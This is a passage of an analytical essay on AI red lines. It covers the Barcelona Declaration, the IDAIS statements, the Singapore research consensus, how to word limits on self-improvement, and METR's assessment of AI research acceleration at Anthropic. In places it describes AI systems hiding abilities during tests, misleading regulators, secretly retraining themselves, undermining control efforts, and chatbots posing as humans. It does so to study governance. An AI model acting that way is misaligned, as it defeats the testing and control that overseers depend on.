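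The demand about chatbots addresses automated accounts that posed as people to spread false information, sway voters or extort money. It is the easiest demand to check, because a chatbot either discloses what it is or doesn't. Yet its wording is the most tentative in the text. Disclosure is described as "a possible solution" that the authorities "could possibly" implement through watermarking and make mandatory in Europe. The EU's AI Act later included a similar disclosure duty.

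There are two versions of the declaration. The one on the IIIA website has six headings, as does B·Debate's synopsis of the meeting. The 2018 paper reprints what it calls the complete text, dated 8 March 2017, but with eight headings, because scope and investment have become separate items. On the website, accountability is "clearly a precondition for sound deployment", while the reprint contains a considerably stronger commitment, that "we should not allow widespread application usage" until somebody solves the accountability problem. A person who signed one version did not necessarily agree to the other. Drafters can avoid this problem by finalizing the text before they collect signatures and giving any later version its own number and list of signatories.

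### The authors' account in 2018

Steels and López de Mántaras gave two reasons for the initiative. They wanted a debate within Europe because most earlier efforts had come from the English-speaking world. They also wanted AI researchers and developers to be heard in a discussion that social scientists, lawyers and consultancies had dominated.

They then went through the declaration point by point. Their report on progress was candid:

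- **Investment:** France had announced a €1.5 billion plan, and the EU had selected a consortium for a €20 million project to share AI resources. Most other plans were still statements of intent.
- **Prudence:** Things had got worse. After Facebook researchers trained two programs to negotiate with each other, newspapers reported that the company had shut them down for inventing a secret language. The researchers had never mentioned stopping the experiment for that reason.
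- **Reliability:** Nobody had set up a mechanism for certifying AI systems.
- **Accountability:** It was still very unclear how deep learning could explain its decisions. The authors now wanted explanations that answer a contrastive question, such as why a system produced output A instead of output B.
- **Disclosure:** In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings and inserted "uh" into its speech. After a backlash, the company promised that it would identify itself. The authors called this a violation of their recommendation and proposed a legal duty to disclose.
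- **Autonomy:** Most questions remained open, though a German ministry had issued ethical guidelines for self-driving cars.
- **Human role:** The authors cited a study of breast cancer diagnosis in which a pathologist had an error rate of 3.4% and a deep learning system 7.5%, while the two together had 0.52%.

They also wrote that the declaration had given "additional impetus" to initiatives in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and the UK. Some of the evidence for this is thin. The Danish document is a Microsoft report. The Belgian one is a position paper for the Royal Flemish Academy by Steels, Berendt and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence*, so it mostly shows that Steels kept working on the subject. The paper's reference to a session of the Belgian Senate is better evidence that legislators had at least heard of the declaration.

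### Technical judgements that events have overtaken

The division of labour between data-driven and knowledge-based AI has not lasted. Language models, which are data-driven, now write software, answer specialists' questions and prove new mathematical theorems, all of which the declaration would have assigned to knowledge-based AI. Its statement that human expertise "still far outstrips artificial intelligence" in almost any area is also out of date. So is the related claim that machines do especially badly on cases missing from their training data, since a new theorem is by definition such a case.

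The expectation that developers would combine the two approaches has proved more accurate. Language models run ordinary programs to do calculations and use symbolic proof checkers to verify their mathematics. But these systems rely far more on their learned part than the signatories expected.

López de Mántaras's views have changed less than the technology has. *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?* (López de Mántaras and Brunet, 2024) repeats the division almost word for word and places superintelligence among the myths. The abstract of his February 2026 lecture, *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?* (López de Mántaras, 2026), uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of skills without comprehension to describe current systems. He may be right, because success at a task shows that a system can do it but doesn't settle whether the system understands what it is doing. Most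 of the declaration's demands, however, depend on what a system can do.

The declaration also places some worries about AI overtaking humans "more in the domain of science fiction than reality". In 2018 the same authors went further: "To researchers in the field this risk seems far-fetched." This was too sweeping even then, since many researchers at Asilomar had just endorsed a principle on systems that improve or copy themselves. In a later editorial in *AI*, López de Mántaras, Sierra and Almeda judged general AI to be "really, really, far away" and described every existing system as narrow, able to do only one task or a few closely related ones. A single model now handles thousands of unrelated tasks. Because of the judgement that general AI was far away, the declaration has nothing specific on self-copying, self-improvement or systems that resist being shut down, although under the heading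 on autonomy it describes aligning autonomous systems with human values as an important challenge.

The remarks on testing still hold because a test score is a poor guide to performance in the real world. The demand for explanations needs new wording that requires them to be accurate as well as clear. In 2017 the difficulty was that machine learning systems could not explain their decisions at all. A language model can now explain any decision in language anyone can understand, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the decision. An operator could therefore technically meet the demand with a false account.

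### A code for practitioners in one region

The Barcelona Declaration presents "elements towards a code of conduct for AI practitioners", meaning both developers and users of AI. A code of conduct tells members of a profession how to do their work well, rather than ruling out some of the work altogether as a red line does. The declaration assumes throughout that practitioners will go on building and deploying AI, and it sets conditions for doing so responsibly. For instance, it calls dismissing employees and replacing them with AI "a very serious mistake", but does not ask anyone to forbid the practice.

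Two passages could easily become red lines. One is the stronger version of the accountability clause, which would keep systems that cannot explain their decisions out of widespread use. The other is the clause on chatbots, which would be a behavioural red line if it read "no AI system may pose as a human". The authors later came close to this when they said in *Guiding the smart growth of artificial intelligence* (IOS Press, 2018) that "fooling humans should never be a goal of AI", but nobody asked the signatories to endorse that sentence.

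The declaration's most striking omission is autonomous weapons. The invitation mentioned them, and the 2018 paper warned of an arms race unless the world agreed to reject them as it had chemical weapons and landmines. The declaration illustrates autonomy with self-driving cars. A code for European practitioners was a poor place for a ban that depends on states, but it could have included a pledge to refuse to work on such weapons. López de Mántaras has since said that nobody should build lethal autonomous weapons or applications for mass surveillance or the manipulation of information, and that companies had already crossed "all red lines" for profit, according to Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026), an adaptation of a Computerworld interview.

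Because they were writing for one region, the drafters could name a parliament, an agency and funding bodies that might act on their proposals, and draw on laws and expectations their readers already shared. López de Mántaras doubts that a global ethic for AI is feasible except on very basic matters, and two days would hardly have been enough to negotiate one. The text also addressed practitioners, so signatories could apply some of the demands to their own work without waiting for a government.

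The code had limited reach. Steels and López de Mántaras acknowledged that most AI activity was in the United States and China, and their two cautionary tales involved American developers, Facebook and Google. Even within Europe, no professional body could expel a practitioner who ignored the code. Three of its six headings also depend at least partly on agencies or rule-makers, who had not signed it.

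## Agreeing across rival countries: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The two meetings of 2017 were largely American and European. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 to find out which limits on AI would be acceptable to senior scientists from both China and the West. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists signed a list of five red lines. By the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, AI systems had come close to at least one of those lines, and the scientists were asking mainly for ways to manage such systems.

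### Small meetings by invitation

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists all four among the 19 signatories. ITU dates the meeting to 18–20 October, and the organisers published the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

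Later dialogues have followed much the same pattern. A few dozen scientists and governance specialists meet for two to four days, agree on a statement and sign it. IDAIS's website profiles 25 signatories for Beijing and 33 for Venice. At both meetings, the scientists held the discussions that led to the statement on the first day and presented the result to officials or policymakers on the second. In London, the participants drafted and signed their text over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

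A day is very little time to write five prohibitions and a plan for enforcing them, so somebody probably arrives with a draft. In their accounts, the organisers do not report a vote or say who brings the draft, how the group settles objections, or whether anyone has attended a meeting and declined to sign.

The Venice statement exists in two versions, which suggests its wording was still changing late in the process. In the version Noema printed, new funds for safety research should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. The version in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has "a significant fraction" instead. The two also differ on the safety case, a developer's documented argument that a system is safe. Noema's version requires it to show a low probability of harm, while AGORA's requires a quantitative analysis "that would convince the scientific community".

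The English and Chinese texts do not always match either. The Oxford statement says in English that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but in Chinese that it will. The English text also says that developers "should" satisfy regulators that their most advanced systems will not cross red lines, while the Chinese says they "must" and adds that they need the regulators' approval. The London statement appears in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The English original puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These look like translation errors rather than political compromises. Still, a group that exists to get two countries behind one text should have bilingual signatories compare the versions and state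 which one prevails.

The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, runs the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and became independent in the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI recounts in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants to it, totalling $1,167,513, for work on AI policy. The organisers have not said what a meeting costs or what share local co-hosts pay. That share matters because the co-hosts have included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds AI models.

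### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with the Cold War, when coordination between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". It then proposes red lines as a way for countries to coordinate on AI:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to make a copy of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
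2. **Power seeking.** No AI system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
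5. **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

All five are behavioural red lines, although words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave room for argument about what counts as a breach. The third is the only one that refers to existing treaties, and the only one about what people do with an AI system's help rather than what the system does by itself.

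The red line on replication goes further than the Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement, which required only strict control measures. But it does not ban AI systems from developing their successors. A laboratory could leave most of that work to AI and still comply, as long as its staff approved and assisted each step.

The line on deception protects the other four. Regulators mostly find out what a system can do by testing it. If the system can recognise a test and hide an ability, they can't learn much from a good result or know whether the system is close to any of the other lines.

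The signatories called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at future dialogues. The Venice and London statements add no further lines.

### Keeping systems from crossing the lines

The rest of the Beijing statement is about enforcement. It calls on governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they know about the most advanced AI in their territory and can stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators should adopt requirements that match across countries, and a country's access to global markets should depend on whether an international audit finds that its rules meet the global standard. In the longer run, states should set up multilateral institutions to govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work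 as well as people can.

Making market access conditional would put more pressure on states than on individual companies. A company in a country with lax rules could lose foreign customers even if its own models were safe, so it would have a reason to push for stricter rules at home. The pressure would be weakest on countries with large home markets for AI, such as the US and China.

The signatories also wanted researchers to develop tests for each red line before there was any serious risk of a system crossing it. Developers would bear the burden of proof, which they could meet with rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, repeating the figure from Oxford.

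On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That enthusiasm, expressed in a private meeting, did not commit them to anything, and FAR.AI named none of the officials and reported no promise from them. The account also comes from the hosts, since FAR.AI still housed the Safe AI Forum at the time. Still, the meeting shows that the scientists could present a proposal for binding limits on AI to powerful people in China within a day of agreeing on it.

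### From shutdown orders to a legal compact

| Dialogue | Hosts | Danger stressed | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Misuse now, loss of control later | Register and audit powerful models; shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five kinds of behaviour | Five red lines, with market access tied to compliance |
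| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Catastrophe that could come at any time | Emergency plans, safety cases, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Systems that deceive people and escape control | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Legally fixed thresholds for testing and delaying models, and stronger defences |

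The Oxford statement asked for red lines but did not specify any. It called for the "immediate termination" of any system that crossed one, including every copy, through shutdown procedures that governments would maintain together. Russell was blunter in the press release, saying that developers "cannot build or deploy their systems" if they could not show that their approach was safe.

The Venice meeting concentrated on enforcing the red lines drawn up at the earlier Beijing meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The scientists' main addition was an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model might be getting close to a red line. If the red line is self-copying, for example, a regulator might set the threshold at a model that completes half of the necessary steps in a test. Models below the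 threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, and the state could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

The scientists in Venice also considered how one state could know that another was complying, a question the Beijing list had left open. They proposed research into ways for states to check safety claims and declarations of large training runs without exposing secrets. These might include independent audits, tamper-evident software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over what AI can do.

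In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) considers this the main change in a text that otherwise repeats much of the earlier statements. Concordia AI follows AI safety in China, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. The scientists now asked for "verifiable" red lines and wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

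The London statement instead focuses on people who misuse AI, particularly criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. It predicts that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain access to some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It does not use the phrase "red line", and it mentions loss of control only as a later risk, for which the current risk of misuse should serve as a warning.

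For cyberattacks, the London statement's most important proposal is that governments and developers jointly set capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The thresholds should be set "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". In Seoul two years earlier, companies had promised to set such thresholds themselves. The London statement would give governments a role in the decision and make it legally binding, although it doesn't specify whether the compact would be a treaty, a statute or a set of contracts. Delays would matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release. During a delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model and use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

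On biology, the scientists asked developers to filter dangerous material out of training data and to limit the riskiest capabilities to vetted users. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and graded oversight modelled on biosafety levels, a laboratory scale similar to the one biologists drew up at Asilomar in 1975. Graded oversight is more practical for biology than for general-purpose AI as a whole, because regulators already rank pathogens and experiments by danger.

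The London statement is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The fourth Beijing red line is that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. In London the scientists wrote that some frontier systems could now execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. They did not say the line had been crossed, and whether it had may depend on how much human direction those operations needed. But by the reasoning of the Oxford statement, a system that had crossed it would have to be switched off along with all its copies, whereas the London statement recommends checking the identity of users for the systems it describes.

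There is a practical case for the change. Companies had already built these systems, defenders could use them too, and a demand to destroy them would have failed. Still, when systems approached one of the red lines, the people who had drawn it changed what they were asking for.

The London forecast can't be judged until April 2027. Three months after the meeting, the Singapore AI Safety Institute reported a broad expectation among scientists that advanced offensive cyber capabilities would spread and cause disruption within months. It estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The report supports the forecast but isn't fully independent evidence, because all four founders of IDAIS sit on its steering committee. The forecast is also easy to satisfy, since "certain" capabilities could mean only one or two.

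### Agreeing on research in Singapore

In April 2025, Singapore brought together a wider group of scientists, from competing countries and companies, at a conference on the narrower question of which AI safety problems most needed research. The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). According to Euronews (2025), it covers how to assess AI systems, make them trustworthy and control them.

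More than 100 participants from 13 countries contributed to the second version, which came out in July 2026 after a meeting in May. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others worked for government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea or for the EU's AI Office. All contributed as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers.

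The organisers have been more open about the drafting than the IDAIS organisers, and they name three lead writers. The 2025 version combined proposals from other lists of research priorities and from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science backed by 29 governments. The updated draft went to the steering committee and every participant, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. There was apparently no vote on individual priorities, so outsiders can't tell how much support each one had.

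The 2026 version adds a fourth task, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing AI agents, which act for their users with little supervision. For example, an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it.

The document describes itself as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". Its guide for policymakers only sorts the research topics by policy area, such as child safety or biological security. One of the research priorities is to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for systems that undermine human control. Several of the scientists who helped lead the effort had already announced such lines in Beijing two years earlier.

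The contributors say competitors can agree on research because much of it is an "area of mutual interest", meaning that a developer can share the results without losing much of its competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but still exchange safety information, because any crash damages trust in flying. Similarly, a better test for dangerous capabilities helps the company that invents it and also helps its rivals avoid an accident that would hurt the whole industry.

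A country that pays for research on testing gets a useful test whether or not its rival does the same. But if it forbids its companies to release a certain kind of model, it immediately gives up sales and perhaps military advantage, and it gains much less if its rival releases the model anyway. Each side therefore wants proof that the other is complying before it commits to a prohibition. The verification methods that the Venice statement called for are meant to supply this proof, but most have yet to be developed.

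A research agenda that everyone can accept is also easier to write than a red line. If one participant worries about loss of control and another about deepfakes, the writers can include both topics without either participant giving anything up. In a red line, a single word can decide whether a company may sell its product. An official or a company scientist can sign a list of research topics without seeming to announce their employer's policy, which would be much harder with a call for a ban.

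Some safety research can be harmful to share. A thorough test of whether a model can attack a power grid, for example, produces knowledge about how to attack one. The Singapore report also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A more serious limitation is that a lack of research may not be the main problem. The report acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Incentives are a matter of policy, which the contributors had excluded from their scope.

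### Whom a small group can speak for

The IDAIS organisers chose a much smaller group to take on the harder subject. Critics of the 1975 and 2017 meetings at Asilomar objected that invited experts had settled questions that concerned everyone, and the same objection applies to IDAIS. A few dozen people have no mandate from other AI researchers, let alone from China or the United States.

The Safe AI Forum defends the format on the grounds that it is meant to promote cooperation among governments and others "in the most important AI jurisdictions". For that purpose, the participants' seniority and access to decision makers matter more than their number. Noema, a magazine published by the co-host in Venice, compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences. About thirty scientists from East and West attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957. The magazine credits the conferences with influencing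 treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Pugwash is good evidence that a small unofficial group can be useful to rival states, but weaker evidence that the International Dialogues will be, since people remember Pugwash because it succeeded. The governments that heard from the Pugwash scientists also owned the nuclear weapons. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a persuaded official would still have to regulate those companies.

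Noema also argues that "disinterested scientists" can offset the influence of large technology companies, but that description fits some signatories better than others. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a member of Anthropic's technical staff signed in Venice. Many of the other signatories work on AI safety and would benefit if developers and governments spent a third of their research budgets on it. Officials listen to the signatories partly because they are close to the technology, which also gives them a stake in the outcome.

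The signatories are a poor sample of the field. At least ten of the 19 people who signed at Oxford also signed in Beijing and Venice, so the first three statements are closer to one group's developing view than to three separate agreements. The signatories' listed affiliations are all in China, Singapore, Europe and North America. The statements also assume that AI might escape human control, so López de Mántaras, who considers superintelligence a myth, would probably not have signed them.

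People who oppose limits on AI often argue that China would never accept them. If they mean that no senior Chinese scientist would, the dialogues' Beijing statement disproves the claim, because 13 of its 25 signatories were from China, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. A few well-placed signatories are enough to show that agreement is possible, but not how common it is.

The statements also do not show what the Chinese government thinks. The organisers report meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but describe no equivalent with the US government. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the signatories, met the city's Communist Party secretary and a vice minister of science. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not reveal which risks they discussed.

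DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference, describes the speech as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But it says it is unclear whether China's leaders worry in the same way as safety researchers about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Chinese leaders and IDAIS scientists could therefore both call for human control of AI but disagree about which systems to prohibit.

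## Wording a red line so that a breach can be recognised

People who sign the same red line may later disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. A drafter can prevent much of this by stating who must obey, which act or capability the line covers, how much of it is too much, what exceptions apply, and who checks. A limit on AI systems that improve AI is a good one to practise on because scientists at Asilomar and in Beijing wrote two very different versions, and both can now be tested against evidence from inside an AI company.

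### What makes a red line usable

The World Economic Forum article by Russell and his co-authors, published in March 2025, describes three properties that an effective red line would ideally have:

- **Clarity:** people can define the prohibited behaviour precisely and measure it.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation does severe harm and is clearly outside what society accepts.
- **Universality:** the line applies in the same way in every context, place and period.

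The article lists nine possible red lines and notes that some of them fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effect depends on the user's intent and knowledge. For example, a remark that means nothing to a novice may give a chemist the missing step. Red lines on defamation and discrimination are not universal, because the law on both differs from country to country.

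Russell and his co-authors also wanted red lines to be hard to comply with, so that developers would have to build safer systems instead of just filtering what a model writes. A drafter need not share this aim, because a prohibition that is easy to obey and easy to check is still worth having.

Self-replication is one of the nine examples, but self-improvement is not. Self-improvement would do badly on the first two properties. "Improve" could mean anything from fixing a bug to training a successor, and few people would call all of this work obviously unacceptable, since AI companies already use their models for much of it. A drafter therefore has to identify the kinds of self-improvement that most people would condemn.

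### The drafter's five choices

A red line should specify who must obey it. Naming only the company that trains the model leaves out a customer who uses the model to build a better one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model and lets it retrain itself. The Beijing line begins "No AI system" and names none of these people. The IDAIS statement from Venice partly addresses this by requiring frontier AI developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the lines.

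A red line that prohibits an act isn't breached until a system performs it, which may be too late. If the line prohibits a capability instead, regulators can test for it before release, but the line also rules out systems that would never misbehave. The IDAIS statement from Beijing uses both forms. It forbids systems to "take actions" that unduly increase their power, and it forbids them to "be able to" copy or improve themselves. A system's capabilities depend partly on its surroundings. A model with access to its own weights and a large computing cluster can do things that the same model can't do on an isolated test machine, so a red line on capabilities should specify what access testers must give the model.

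The OECD site's article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, recommends starting with two boundaries. On one side is behaviour that is definitely acceptable, on the other is behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, and experts then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For self-improvement, the cases might be these:

- **Acceptable:** an engineer asks a model to find a fault in some training code, reads the correction and runs the training.
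- **Unacceptable:** a model obtains computing power without anybody's knowledge and trains a stronger successor.
- **Grey:** a thousand AI agents design, run and select experiments overnight, and a manager approves the combined result in the morning.

The article treats power seeking as a hard case. It suggests defining it as an action that substantially increases a system's future ability to achieve its goals, but this definition might still catch an agent that installs a useful program. According to the article, copying or improving without approval should be easier to define, because both involve identifiable actions. This is truer of copying than of improvement, which comes in degrees.

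A numerical red line is clear only if it states what is being measured, from what starting point and over what period. For example, "twice as fast" could refer to how quickly researchers finish experiments or how quickly models improve, and a company can double one without doubling the other.

The Beijing line makes an exception for self-improvement that has explicit human approval and assistance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes as Anthropic's chief science officer that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Oversight is a weaker condition than approval, since a person can oversee a process by watching it. Even a line that requires approval should state who may give it, what that person must have seen, and how much work one approval covers. If a director can approve a year of automated research with one signature,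 the exception will cover nearly everything the line was supposed to stop.

A developer that checks its own compliance with a red line knows the most about its systems, but it also has the strongest reason to find that it has complied. An outside checker needs access to unreleased models and internal records, and permission to publish a verdict.

The table shows how the two texts by scientists and a typical threshold on the speed of research handle these choices. The Asilomar text is principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*.

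| Choice | Asilomar principle, 2017 | Beijing line, 2024 | Threshold on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Not named | Not named in the line | The developer of the models |
| What it covers | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves | The ability of a system to improve or copy itself | The rate at which a developer's models improve |
| How much | Enough to allow a rapid increase in quality or quantity | Any amount | A stated multiple of an earlier rate |
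| Exceptions | Permitted under "strict safety and control measures" | Permitted with human approval and assistance | Permitted below the threshold, or with the required safeguards |
| Who checks | Not named | Developers supply proof under national rules | Whoever the text appoints |

### Three wordings and one set of facts

From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

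Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on a capability index maintained by Anthropic had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be different for messier work.

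These facts are not enough to decide whether Anthropic had followed the Asilomar principle. Even if general assistants count as "designed" to improve themselves, a measurement of speed can't show whether Anthropic's controls are strict, as the principle requires.

Speed is also irrelevant to the Beijing line, which depends on human approval and assistance. A model that secretly retrained itself would cross it even if the result were barely better than before. METR's estimate therefore shows neither a breach nor compliance. To establish compliance, somebody would have to test whether Anthropic's models can improve themselves without help.

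A threshold on speed fits the evidence best, but whether it has been crossed still depends on the wording. A text might, for example, set the threshold at twice the earlier rate.

| The threshold is met if | METR's figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate from Anthropic's index is at least 2 | 1.9 | Not met |
| The evidence cannot rule out a rate of 2 | Interval reaches 2.8 | Met |
| The evidence rules out any rate below 2 | Interval starts at 1.5 | Not met |
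| The estimate that includes all developers' models is at least 2 | 1.4 | Not met |
| AI alone accounts for a rate of at least 2 | About 1.7 | Not met |

The last figure follows from METR's guess about the role of AI. The rate rose by 90%, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.72 times what it was. This assumes that the effects of the different causes add up, which they may not.

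Under the wording in the second row, the threshold applies whenever nobody can rule out the acceleration, so a developer with poor evidence has to take precautions. Under the third row's wording, it applies only after somebody has proved the acceleration, so the same developer can carry on and has a reason not to collect better evidence. The Beijing statement put the burden of proof on developers, so a threshold consistent with it would use the second row's wording.

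The result also depends on the baseline period. If the text compared each year with the one before and Anthropic kept up its new pace for another year, the rate would fall from 1.9 to 1.0, well under the threshold. Comparing every year with March 2024 to October 2025 avoids this.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and a long argument about whether the company had met it depended on small differences. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in its public risk report of August. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

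METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic had crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

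On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, so Anthropic did not have to settle whether 1.97 was close enough to 2.

A threshold that includes expected progress can take effect while there is still time to prepare. But the trigger then depends on a company's own forecast, which outsiders can't easily check and a less candid company could understate. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring the company to file its forecasts with a regulator, who could compare them with the results a year later.

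A breach would occur only if Anthropic failed to take the action that the threshold triggers, so the company's statement was not an admission of one. A text that defines the numerical threshold well but omits the action is therefore incomplete.

The episode also shows how much work it takes to check a speed threshold. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, particularly for a limit on acceleration, because publishing proof of a breach might help rivals commit one. It is also a reason to give the evidence to a public authority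 that can keep it secret, so that the verdict does not depend on a company's permission.

Evidence that is easier to gather is much weaker. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Looking only at released models is not enough either. Mowshowitz argues that someone who did so could conclude that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that the acceleration becomes clear once internal models are included.

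### Perplexity as a shared measure

A different approach is to limit how capable a model may become, however its developer built it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits on 22 November 2026. The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safeguards improve, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It suggests perplexity as a measure of capability.

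Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the next three tokens in the passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

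Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A small change in the number can therefore accompany a very large change in ability.

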